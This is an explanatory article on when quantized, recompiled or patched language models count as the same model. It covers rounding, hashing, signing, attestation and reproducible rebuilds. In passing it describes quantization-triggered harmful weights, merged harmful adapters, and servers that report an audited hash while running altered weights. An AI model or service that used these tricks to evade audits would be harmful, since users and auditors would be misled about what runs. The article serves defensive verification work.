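# When quantized, recompiled or patched models count as the same model

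## What quantizing, recompiling and patching do to a model

An AI model is a large set of numbers and a recipe for computing with them. Most widely used models exist in many versions. The developer publishes one, then other people compress it, rewrite the software that runs it or train it a little further, and the results usually keep the original name. Model identity is the question of when two such versions count as the same model. It matters to anyone who wants to apply a finding about one version to another, such as a safety test result, a benchmark score, a regulator's approval or a cryptographic proof about what a model computed.

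Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta lets anyone download, is a typical case. Its 16-bit version takes up 14.96 GiB. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) compared that version with thirteen smaller files made from it on five benchmarks. One of these, a 4-bit file (Q4_K_M), is 69% smaller and fits on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, which the 16-bit file does not. Most people who run models on their own machines use smaller files like this. The 4-bit file scored almost as well on average (69.15 against 69.47), but in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found other compressed models that kept their quality scores and refused far fewer harmful requests. The 16-bit and 4-bit files hold different numbers, but an evaluator who tests the first and a user who chats with the second would both say they were using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

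Those numbers are the model's weights. Training sets them, and Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the program uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one point in an answer where the probabilities were 49.75% for "know", 43.91% for "have" and 3.18% for "need". The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, here "know". Under sampling it draws at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "have" about 44% of the time.

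### Rounding four weights by hand

Quantization rounds a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, to store them in fewer bits. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the basic rule. The quantizer divides the largest absolute value in a group of weights by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits, to get a step size. It then rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of the step and stores only which multiple it was.

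Quantizing the four weights −0.80, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.07 to 4 bits uses a step of 0.10, which is the largest absolute value, 0.80, divided by 8.

| Weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored integer | Value used when running | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.50 | +0.04 |
| 0.36 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 |

No error here can exceed half a step, 0.05, but the errors can add up. If the program multiplies each of the four weights by an input of 1 and sums the products, the original weights give 0.09 and the rounded ones give 0.20. Nobody can recover the original weights from the 4-bit file, either, because a weight of 0.42 would have become a 4 just as 0.36 did.

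With 8 bits, the same rule gives a step of 0.00625. The largest error among the four weights falls to 0.0025, and the sum is about 0.094. Under the standard approximation that Kurt uses, each extra bit cuts the variance of the rounding error by a factor of about four.

The 16-bit formats also round, but much more finely. After training, most models are in FP16 or BF16. Both are floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits and a separate exponent for the size of the number. FP16 stores 10 bits of digits, while BF16 stores 7 and uses the other 3 for the exponent, which gives it a wider range of sizes. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 1.00012, which both formats store as exactly 1.0, while the 32-bit format FP32 stores it to within about 0.00000004.

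An 8-bit integer can take 256 values and a 4-bit integer only 16, so these formats store a separate scale for each small block of weights. In the simpler formats of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, 32 weights share one scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation lists an average of 8.50 bits per weight in the 8-bit format Q8_0. The extra half bit comes from the 16-bit scale stored with each block. Q4_K_M averages 4.89, partly because it keeps some parts of the model at higher precision than others.

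### The same label, different rounding

Rounding every weight to its nearest step is the simplest method, but often not the best. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights in turn, and after each one it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to cancel the error. It works out these adjustments by running a small sample of text through the model. Suppose the four inputs from the table are always equal in the sample. Rounding 0.46 up to 0.50 adds 0.04, so GPTQ takes 0.02 off each of the two remaining weights. The third is now 0.34 and rounds down to 0.30, and the fourth, after its own correction, rounds to 0.10 as before. The sum is 0.10, much closer to the true 0.09 than the 0.20 that plain rounding gave. The step and file size are the same as with plain rounding, but the third weight is stored as 3 instead of 4.

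A rounding error in a weight affects the result in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. An error of 0.03 shifts the result by 0.3 when the input is 10, but by 0.003 when the input is 0.1. AWQ therefore uses a text sample to find the channels with large inputs, multiplies their weights by some factor before rounding, and divides the inputs by the same factor. Doubling the fourth weight gives 0.14, which rounds to 0.10. Because the input is halved, this acts as a weight of 0.05, and the error shrinks from +0.03 to −0.02. In a 6.7-billion-weight model at 3 bits, Lin and colleagues doubled the weights in the 1% of channels that mattered most. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 23.54 to 11.92. The 16-bit original scored 10.86.

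GGUF is a file format that packs the weights, quantized or not, together with the metadata that a program such as llama.cpp needs to load them. The format specifies how the integers and scales are stored, but not which integer each weight gets. The method in *GSQ* (2026) changes some of the integers in a published GGUF file and writes the result back in the same format. For Qwen3-8B in the 2-bit format Q2_K, this raised the average test score from 50.03 to 56.28.

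A label such as Q4_K_M does not identify a single set of weights. llama.cpp's quantization tool lets the user weight the rounding by an "importance matrix" computed from sample text, leave the output layer unrounded, or choose a different format for particular layers, so two people can publish Q4_K_M files of the same model with different weights. The useful unit is the build, meaning one quantized file made by a given tool with given settings. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which tests whether compressed models can still define rare words, found Q4_K_M stable for every file of a billion weights or more except one, a build of Llama-3.2-1B by the company Unsloth that lost 5%. It recommends validating each file separately.

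Some 4-bit files are rounded from different weights than the published 16-bit ones. In quantization-aware training, the developer simulates rounding during training so that rounding the final weights does little damage. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announced such versions of its Gemma 4 family in 2026. For the largest model, with 31 billion weights, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the memory needed as 64.0 GB in BF16 and 19.2 GB in the 4-bit format Q4_0. Google also offers the weights from the quantization-aware run at 16 bits, for conversion into other formats. "Gemma 4 31B" therefore refers to two different sets of 16-bit weights, both from Google.

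### Same weights, new software or a new chip

A model's results can change even when its weights don't, because floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078), so each sum is rounded to the nearest multiple. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 then gives 1.0043, which is just past the halfway point and rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1.0 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.0. FP32 gives the same answer in either order for these numbers, but other sums in FP32 do depend on the order.

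A model needs billions of such additions for each token, and a chip does many of them in parallel. Kernels, the routines that carry out single operations such as a matrix multiplication, differ between chips and software releases, and so does the order in which they add. Some kernels also round intermediate results to 8 bits, as Kurt notes of llama.cpp. Recompiling a model means translating it into instructions for another chip or with newer software, which can change the kernels, the order in which they add and how they round.

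Another common difference is the fused multiply-add, a single instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once, at the end. Without it, a chip rounds the product and then rounds again after the addition. On an imaginary machine that keeps three significant digits, computing 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 with two roundings gives 0, because the product, 1.0201, is rounded to 1.02 before the subtraction. With one rounding, the answer is 0.0001.

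Differences this small usually change nothing a user would notice, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues compared the answer quoted earlier with a second answer to the same question. In the second, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know", and the two texts differed from that word on. Such small differences are also one reason the same hosted model can answer differently from one run to the next.

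Two programs can perform very differently while reading the same file. In *MemVanta*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2026) ran one 4-bit GGUF file both in llama.cpp and in their own program, which uses different kernels. Their program's peak memory use was 47.5% lower, but it processed the prompt about fourteen times more slowly. The experiment measured memory and speed. Singla and colleagues say a mature release should add, among other things, a check on how far the output scores may drift.

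### Patches

A patch changes the weights on purpose, usually to add a skill, fix a fault or alter the model's manner. The simplest method is full fine-tuning, in which the developer resumes training on new examples and every weight can change. This takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W in the model, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, B and A, and the program computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter, with matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. However, the product BA is as large as W, so adding it can change every entry.

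The user can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it, which means adding BA to W once and saving the result. The merged file contains a single set of weights, with no record of which part came from the patch.

Merging an adapter before quantizing can give different weights from quantizing first and keeping the adapter separate. If an adapter lowers the earlier example weight of 0.36 by 0.02, the patched weight at 16 bits is 0.34. Merging and then quantizing with a step of 0.10 rounds this to 0.30, while quantizing first and keeping the adapter separate gives 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. If the adapter instead raised the weight by 0.02, merging and then quantizing would give 0.40, the same as quantizing the unpatched weight, so the patch would have no effect at this weight. A fault fixed at 16 bits may therefore need to be tested again in the 4-bit build.

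### What an audit is about, and how to name it

An audit, as the term is used here, is a claim that one set of weights, run by particular software with particular settings, gave particular results on particular tests. Kurt's reference run comes with most of the details such a claim needs. The input is a 16-bit GGUF file of 15,317.02 MiB, and the write-up gives the llama.cpp release (b7600), the release of the test software, the processors and the prompt template. The audited model is the exact version on which someone carries out an evaluation or a proof. A variant is any version that people make from it by quantizing, recompiling, repackaging or patching. Strictly, the audit covers only the audited model, so applying its results to a variant requires a further reason to think the two are alike.

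An auditor can easily identify the exact weights it audited by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can recompute the hash to check that they hold the audited file and to detect a later substitution.

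The hash identifies only the file's bytes, though. Copying the same weights into a different file format changes the hash. If the original file runs on a chip whose kernels add numbers in a different order, some answers may change while the hash does not. The hash of a 4-bit build has no visible relation to the hash of the 16-bit file it was made from, so comparing hashes cannot distinguish a careful rounding of the audited weights from a file with a harmful patch merged into it.

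Suppose the audited model is the 16-bit Llama file, and four people are running variants of it: a Q4_K_M build, a different maker's Q4_K_M build, the original file on a new kind of chip, and a copy with a merged LoRA adapter. If a model is defined by its bytes, only the person using the new chip is running the audited model. Definitions based on the computation, the outputs or how substantial the modification is give other answers, which also differ from one another.

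## Same model means same bytes, or bytes others can rebuild

The strictest definition counts two models as the same only if their files hold the same bytes. Its main advantage is that checking takes no judgement. A user hashes their copy and sees whether the result matches the hash the auditor published, without needing test questions, a tolerance for differences or trust in whoever supplied the copy.

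Files with matching hashes also hold identical weights, so any finding about the weights of one applies to the other, including future findings. If a researcher discovers next year that the audited file has a hidden fault, everyone with a matching hash will know that their copy has it too. A definition based on test results covers only the behaviour that somebody tested.

### Who relies on matching hashes

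Publishers use hashes to sign their releases. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the common signature format that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, settled on in June 2025. The publisher's software lists the hash of every file in a release, including the weights, tokenizer and configuration files, and the publisher signs the list with a private key. The package *model-signing 1.1.1* checks a download by verifying the signature, recomputing each file's hash and comparing it with the signed list. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that two large model collections, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the format.

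Registries use hashes to recognise files. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, compares hashes to avoid storing the same upload twice, according to *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025). The *gguf index*, a registry from the company Mozilla.ai, lets users trace a file on their disk to its source. It computes the file's SHA-256 hash and returns every indexed repository that hosts exactly that file, including in older revisions.

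None of this helps someone who queries a model on another company's server, because they never see the file. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models for its customers, has a way to prove which weights its servers load. It packs the weights into a read-only disk image, splits the image into 4 KB blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes together in groups until one 32-byte root hash remains. The server runs in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that issues a signed report covering the software it started with and the root hash. The operating system then checks every block it reads against the root hash and returns an error if any bit is wrong. Tinfoil argues that checking a signature once, after the download, would not be enough, because whoever controls the machine could alter the disk afterwards.

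The checks make loading the model from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but they stop once the weights are in the GPU's memory. Anyone can repeat the packaging of a public model and compare root hashes. Customers can't do that for a private model, but they can confirm that today's root hash matches last month's.

A hash of the stored file can be correct even if the chip ran different weights. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), proposes a signed receipt for every answer, with hashes of the model files, the request and the response. The draft warns that software can quantize weights after loading them, so the running model may differ numerically from the hashed files. For example, a service could load the audited 16-bit file, round its weights to 8 bits in memory and still truthfully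 report the audited hash.

### Different bytes, same weights

The strict definition also rejects copies whose differences don't matter. Developers publish large models as several files, and the same weights can be split into four files instead of eight. The signed list in *model-signing 1.1.1* pairs each file's path with its hash, so the re-split copy would not match it. Tsyrulnikov allows three ways of computing the model hash: over a single weights file, over all the files joined in order of filename, or over a list of per-file hashes. The re-split copy would have a different hash under any of them. Correcting a spelling mistake in a GGUF file's metadata would also change the file's hash.

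Lossless compression changes nearly every byte of a model's file but none of its weights. BF16 spends 8 of its 16 bits on the exponent, enough for 256 values. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found that the models they examined used only about 40 of them, some far more often than others. Their format, DFloat11, replaces each exponent with a code that is shorter for common values and keeps the other 8 bits as they are, for an average of about 11 bits per weight. The GPU expands each part of the model back to BF16 just before using it and then discards the expanded copy. The format reduces the memory needed for Llama-3.1-405B from 812 GB to 551 GB, and the outputs are identical bit for bit.

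Converting weights to a wider format is just as harmless. BF16 stores the number 1.0078125 as the sixteen bits 0011111110000001. FP32 has the same layout with room for sixteen more bits, so it stores the number as the same sixteen bits followed by sixteen zeros. An FP32 copy of a BF16 model is twice as large and has a different hash, but dropping the zeros recovers the original weights exactly. Running the copy with FP32 arithmetic may change some answers, but the change comes from the arithmetic rather than the weights.

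Such mismatches occur in practice. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) examined a 2-bit build of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini in the model library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Three uploads on Hugging Face held the same weights. Two were byte-for-byte copies of Ollama's file under unrelated names, so comparing hashes identifies them. The third stored the weights in a file with different bytes, so only comparing the weights themselves could identify it.

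### Hashing the tensors instead of the file

A whole-file checksum changes whenever somebody edits a model file's metadata, so the remedy is to hash only the weights. A model stores its weights in arrays called tensors, typically a few hundred of them, and a program can hash each one separately. The llama.cpp tool *llama-gguf-hash* does this for GGUF files, and the manual page for Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026) also lists an option to check a file against a saved list of hashes. The tool's default hash function, xxh64, is fast but doesn't protect against deliberate forgery, so an auditor should choose the SHA-256 option.

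Two programs get the same hash for the same tensor only if they feed the numbers to the hash function in the same way. A matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) can go in row by row, as 1, 2, 3, 4, or column by column, as 1, 3, 2, 4. Some machines store the two bytes of a BF16 number in the opposite order from others. A canonical form is a set of rules that settles all such choices, so that each set of weights has exactly one sequence of bytes. *H-CRSPV* (2026), a scheme for verifying model releases, fixes the width of each number, the byte order, the order of coordinates, the length and the division into blocks. It also requires software to reject duplicate names before computing anything.

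The order in which tensors are hashed matters too. The planned check in Patodiya's study hashed tensors in the order they appeared in each file, and it reported every rebuilt model as different from the published one. A comparison that ignored the order found that they were identical. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, proposes hashing all the weight tensors "in canonical order" but does not define that order, so two implementers could both follow the draft and publish different hashes for the same model.

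*Sentry* (2025) hashes the tensors in GPU memory rather than the model file, and combines the results into one value for the model. One of its hash functions gives the same result whatever order the blocks arrive in, so Sentry adds each block's position before hashing. Otherwise, somebody could rearrange the weights without changing the hash.

A canonical form also needs a rule for number formats. If the program widens every weight to FP32 before hashing, then a BF16 file, its FP32 copy and its DFloat11 version all get the same hash. If it hashes each tensor in its stored format, they get three different hashes. The first rule suits an auditor better, because all three files hold the weights the auditor tested.

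Tensor hashes cover only a model's weights, but other parts can matter a great deal. Chat models use a template of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Patodiya found two community files of the programming model deepseek-coder-6.7B that carried no template, so Ollama fell back on a generic one. On a benchmark of 164 programming tasks, the two files solved 16 and 18 with the generic template, and 98 and 101 with the model's documented one. An auditor should therefore publish separate hashes for the weights, the tokenizer and the template, so that users can see which part has changed.

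Relaxing tensor identity to allow a few differing bits would probably make it a poor test for patched models. Wang and colleagues use the average number of differing bits per weight to sort 311 models into families. The weights of three models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B differed from the original's by small amounts clustered around zero, while those of models from the separately trained Mistral family were much further away. A threshold on such a distance would easily tell Llama from Mistral, but an auditor needs to tell Llama from a patched Llama, which is close to the original by construction.

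### Rebuilding a quantized file

A 4-bit build won't match the 16-bit weights under any hashing method, because the numbers are different. Under a wider definition, the build still counts as the same model if anyone can repeat the declared quantization on the audited weights and get the same result bit for bit. The final check is still a comparison of hashes, which is the main advantage of the strict definition. A successful rebuild also proves that the 4-bit file came from the audited weights and that nobody added anything along the way, whereas a signature on the file proves only who published it.

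*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes what a stranger would need to rebuild a GGUF file.

| Input | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Weights | The full-precision file that the quantizer reads |
| Recipe | The number format for each tensor |
| Calibration data | The importance matrix, which tells the quantizer which rounding errors matter most |
| Non-weight parts | The tokenizer, chat template and metadata |
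| Build environment | The quantizer's release, the compiler, the type of processor and the floating-point settings |

The build environment can change the quantized bytes because of how Q4_K_M and related formats choose the scale for each block of weights. The quantizer searches for the scale that gives the smallest total rounding error, rather than computing it directly from the largest weight. When two scales are almost equally good, the last digits of the error calculation decide between them, and those digits depend on whether the compiler used fused multiply-adds, which round only once. A different scale can then round some weights in the block to different integers.

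Liu and Tsai tested this by quantizing one 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, with the same llama.cpp release on an Apple M4 and on a Linux PC with an x86 processor. On each machine, ten repeats gave the same file. Three of the four formats they tried, including Q4_K_M, differed between the machines. The exception was Q8_0, which involves no search for a scale. The metadata was identical, and the weights differed in about one byte in 800 of the scales and one in 3,000 of the packed integers. Fused multiply-adds changed a larger share of bytes in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

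This leaves a Q4_K_M build with no single correct hash. In a test with an older llama.cpp release, Liu and Tsai rebuilt a published file four times, on two machines with two compiler settings each, using the publisher's own weights and importance matrix. They got three different files, none of which matched the published one. A verifier in that position cannot tell whether the publisher altered the file or used another compiler. Comparing hashes works only if every environment people actually use produces the same file, or if the publisher records its environment well enough for others to copy it.

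When Liu and Tsai told the compilers on both machines not to fuse multiplications with additions, all four formats matched. The setting barely affected quality in the one model and one collection of text they checked. The perplexity of the Q4_K_M build went from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference about the size of the measurement error. A proposal to build llama.cpp's quantizer this way by default was still open in September 2026.

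### How many published files can others rebuild?

Liu and Tsai checked how often publishers provide these inputs, using the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no weights. In each of the other 198, they examined one file and checked whether a stranger could get the weights and the calibration data, and whether the file recorded the quantizer's version and the environment. None of the 198 passed.

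Every file failed because it did not record the environment, for which GGUF has no field. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the pages on which publishers describe their models. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the fused multiply-add setting. The other inputs were much easier to find. For 148 of the 198 files, the full-precision weights were public somewhere, and the calibration data was available or the file showed no sign of using any. That is an upper bound, because for some fine-tuned models the public weights belong to the parent model. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself must supply the weights.

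The figure of zero reflects only what the repositories disclose, and a verifier who guesses the missing details can do better. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by bartowski, a Hugging Face user who publishes the 16-bit weights and the importance matrix and names the llama.cpp release. The table shows how many tensors in each file they reproduced exactly.

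| File | Tensors | x86, using the model card only | x86, recipe added | Apple, recipe added | Apple, recipe added, no fused multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
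| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

From the card alone, Liu and Tsai rebuilt only one of the eight files correctly. The card listed the format as "Q4_K_M", but for the three Qwen3.5 models the publisher had stored 75 to 100 tensors in formats that differ from llama.cpp's standard Q4_K_M recipe. The finished file lists the format of every tensor, so they copied that list. This isn't circular, because the list fixes only the formats, and the rebuilt weights still have to match. The second missing setting was the fused multiply-add option. It made no difference on the x86 machine, where llama.cpp's default build for these releases does not fuse, but it determined whether the Q4_K_M rebuild was correct on the Apple machine.

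With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 and five on the Apple machine. Two of the Apple failures differed in only one tensor each, which contained blocks of all zeros. The two processors wrote different integer codes for those blocks, but both codes mean zero. The remaining file, Qwen2.5-7B in Q4_K_M, never matched. Its older llama.cpp release compiles the quantizer for the builder's exact processor, and none of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried was the publisher's.

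The recipe was just as important for other models. bartowski published Qwen3.5-0.8B in 23 formats, and the format's name alone reproduced none of the files, while the full recipe reproduced all of them. For a Q4_K_M build of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, the full recipe raised the number of matching tensors from 263 of 363 to all 363. These are favourable cases, because they come from one publisher who discloses more than most and mostly cover one family of models. They show that rebuilding is possible for recent releases, but nobody has measured how often it would succeed across Hugging Face.

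Publishers have to release the importance matrix itself, because naming the calibration text is not enough for others to rebuild it exactly. Liu and Tsai recomputed the matrix for Qwen3.5-0.8B from the same text and weights, with the same llama.cpp release. None of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. For the earlier step, converting the developer's original release into a 16-bit GGUF file, they reproduced the published file exactly for the one model they tested, which links that file to the developer's own weights.

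Software distributors have worked on the same problem for more than a decade. A program's source code may be public, but people run a compiled version, and a malicious or compromised builder could add something during compilation. The reproducible-builds movement makes compilation repeatable, so that independent people can compile the source and compare the result with the distributed program. Debian, a Linux distribution, can now rebuild more than 96% of the packages in one of its releases to identical bytes, even when it deliberately varies the environment. Many of the remaining differences in compiled software come from timestamps, folder names and file order, which builders can strip out or standardize. For the rest, Debian records the build environment alongside the package.

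Only part of this approach works for quantization. llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's location on the publisher's disk into its output, and a verifier can ignore that. But the differences caused by fused multiply-adds are in the weights themselves, and nobody can strip them out. Publishers can either build the quantizer to produce the same output in any environment or record the environment they used, but they generally do neither.

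### What signing and attestation formats record

Existing formats do not require all five inputs. A signature in the format that Maruseac and colleagues describe covers whichever files the publisher chooses to ship. If those include an importance matrix, the signature shows that nobody has altered it, but not that the quantizer used it to make the 4-bit file. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of all the inputs. Independent rebuilders would then post their results to a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, and ordinary users could read the log instead of rebuilding the model.

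Sharif's draft goes further than most. Its record for a quantized model contains hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program. The record omits the calibration data. The program's hash identifies one executable file. Writing about the draft's August 2026 revision, Liu and Tsai point out that someone with a different kind of processor can't learn from that hash how to build an equivalent program.

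For each layer, the record also lists the largest absolute error and the mean squared error between the original and the quantized weights. Sharif recommends that implementers choose their own maximum for each quantization method and reject models that exceed it. This amounts to a third definition, under which a quantized model counts as the same model if its weights are close enough to the audited ones. Checking this takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the build environment.

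Closeness in the weights is a poor guide to closeness in the results. In the four-weight example from the previous section, plain rounding had a largest error of 0.04 and a mean squared error of about 0.0010, and its sum was off by 0.11. GPTQ's rounding had a largest error of 0.06 and a mean squared error of about 0.0015, but its sum was off by only 0.01. A limit of half a step, 0.05, on each weight's error would accept plain rounding and reject GPTQ, even though GPTQ's sum was more accurate. An implementer could loosen the limit for GPTQ, but that would also leave more room for changes unrelated to rounding. Similar limits exist for patches, in proofs that a fine-tune kept its changes within declared bounds.

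### Faithful rebuilds that do not work

A successful rebuild shows where a file came from, but that doesn't make it the same model. Sameness should run in both directions, but anyone can make the 4-bit build from the 16-bit weights and nobody can recover the 16-bit weights from the 4-bit build. Two Q4_K_M builds with different recipes can both be faithful to the audited model while differing from each other. Re-derivation also doesn't limit the transformation. If someone publishes a harmful adapter, anyone can merge it into the audited weights, and everyone who does so the same way will get the same bytes. Rounding every weight to zero is also repeatable. The definition therefore needs a list of acceptable transformations, and drawing up that list requires judgement that a strict comparison of bytes does not.

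Patodiya's study shows that even ordinary quantization needs testing before it goes on the list. In August 2026, Patodiya tested all 305 versions of code-writing models in Ollama's official library that met the study's criteria, including a file size of at most 8 GB. They came from 15 model lines. Each version first attempted 15 short Python tasks. Versions that failed nearly all of them, although more precise versions of the same model did well, went on to HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. Seven versions (2.3%) did not work. Six solved none of the problems and the seventh solved six.

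All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion weights, and they made up 15% of the versions in that group. Four were builds of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two of Llama-3.2-1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. They ran without crashing. When asked for a function that returns the length of a string, a 3-bit Qwen build wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it should do, but no code to do it.

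To check whether the files were corrupt, Patodiya downloaded the original weights for five of the seven and quantized them without an importance matrix, as the files' metadata indicated Ollama had done. All five rebuilds matched Ollama's files. Each Qwen build was identical in all 434 tensors, and the Phi build in all 197 once Patodiya had set 32 of them to the format that Ollama's file used. These files therefore meet the standard of re-derivation, even though they can't write a one-line function.

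When calibrated with an importance matrix, Patodiya's 2-bit builds of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 106 to 113 problems, up from zero, and the builds in one of the 3-bit formats solved 76 to 89. Ollama's 4-bit version solved 132. Another 3-bit format never solved more than 30, whatever the calibration. The calibrated and uncalibrated 2-bit files come from the same weights, carry the same label and follow their recipes equally faithfully, yet calibration raised the share of the benchmark solved from none to about two-thirds.

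The study covers only programming, in one registry, and it does not explain the two Llama builds, because Patodiya did not rebuild them. The count of seven is also conservative, since it leaves out eight other versions that solved 16 problems or fewer. Most of those were builds of a model that scored just as badly at 16 bits. Still, a single case would be enough to show an auditor that a faithful rebuild can lose abilities the original had. An untrusted producer can also prepare 16-bit weights that become harmful only after someone quantizes them honestly.

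Approving recipes in advance would not solve this. The uncalibrated recipe that ruined Qwen2.5-Coder-3B left the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B working, with scores of 13 to 15 on the 15 short tasks. Patodiya recommends that registries screen each low-bit file before publishing it, which takes about 30 seconds of generation per file on one consumer GPU. Patodiya looked more closely at 66 versions that had passed the screen and found none broken. Once a file has passed, its hash is worth publishing, because anyone who reproduces the file bit for bit has the same file that passed.

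## Same model means same computation, up to rounding error

Two people whose files have the same hash can still get different answers if their chips use different kernels. So another definition is that two versions are the same model if they do the same computation with the same weights, apart from rounding error. Anyone using this definition has to decide how much rounding error to allow.

The size of the rounding error can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models in 12 set-ups, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes, always with greedy decoding. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a competition mathematics benchmark, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. This model writes long chains of reasoning, so one changed token early on can lead to a different final answer.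 Two models that answer more directly varied by less than 2 points. When the GPUs did all the arithmetic in FP32, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared for all four models.

### Why the same request gets different answers

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, shows that the order in which a GPU adds numbers when running a model depends on how many requests the server is handling. It also shows that the common explanation, that a GPU does many additions in parallel and combines the results in whatever order its cores finish, is mostly wrong. Computing a model's next token involves no step that depends on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gave exactly the same bits every time.

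A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. Each request contributes rows of numbers that the GPU must add up. When there are many rows, it is fastest to give each core whole rows to add from beginning to end. When there are few rows, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel cuts each row into pieces, has a different core add up each piece, and then adds the partial sums.

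Suppose a machine adds up a row containing 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and rounds each sum to three significant digits. A single core adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100. The same thing happens with the next two numbers, so the result is 100. If two cores split the row, the first gets 100 from the first two numbers and the second gets 0.8 from the last two. Together they make 100.8, which rounds to 101. The exact sum is 101.2.

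A user's answer can change because other people are using the server, even though the server never mixes their text into the request. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

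The fix is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used one kernel configuration for every batch, which reduced its speed by about 20%. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, was harder because it often has to be split across cores. The usual kernel divides the earlier tokens evenly into as many pieces as it needs, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The new kernel uses a fixed piece size, such as 256 tokens, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

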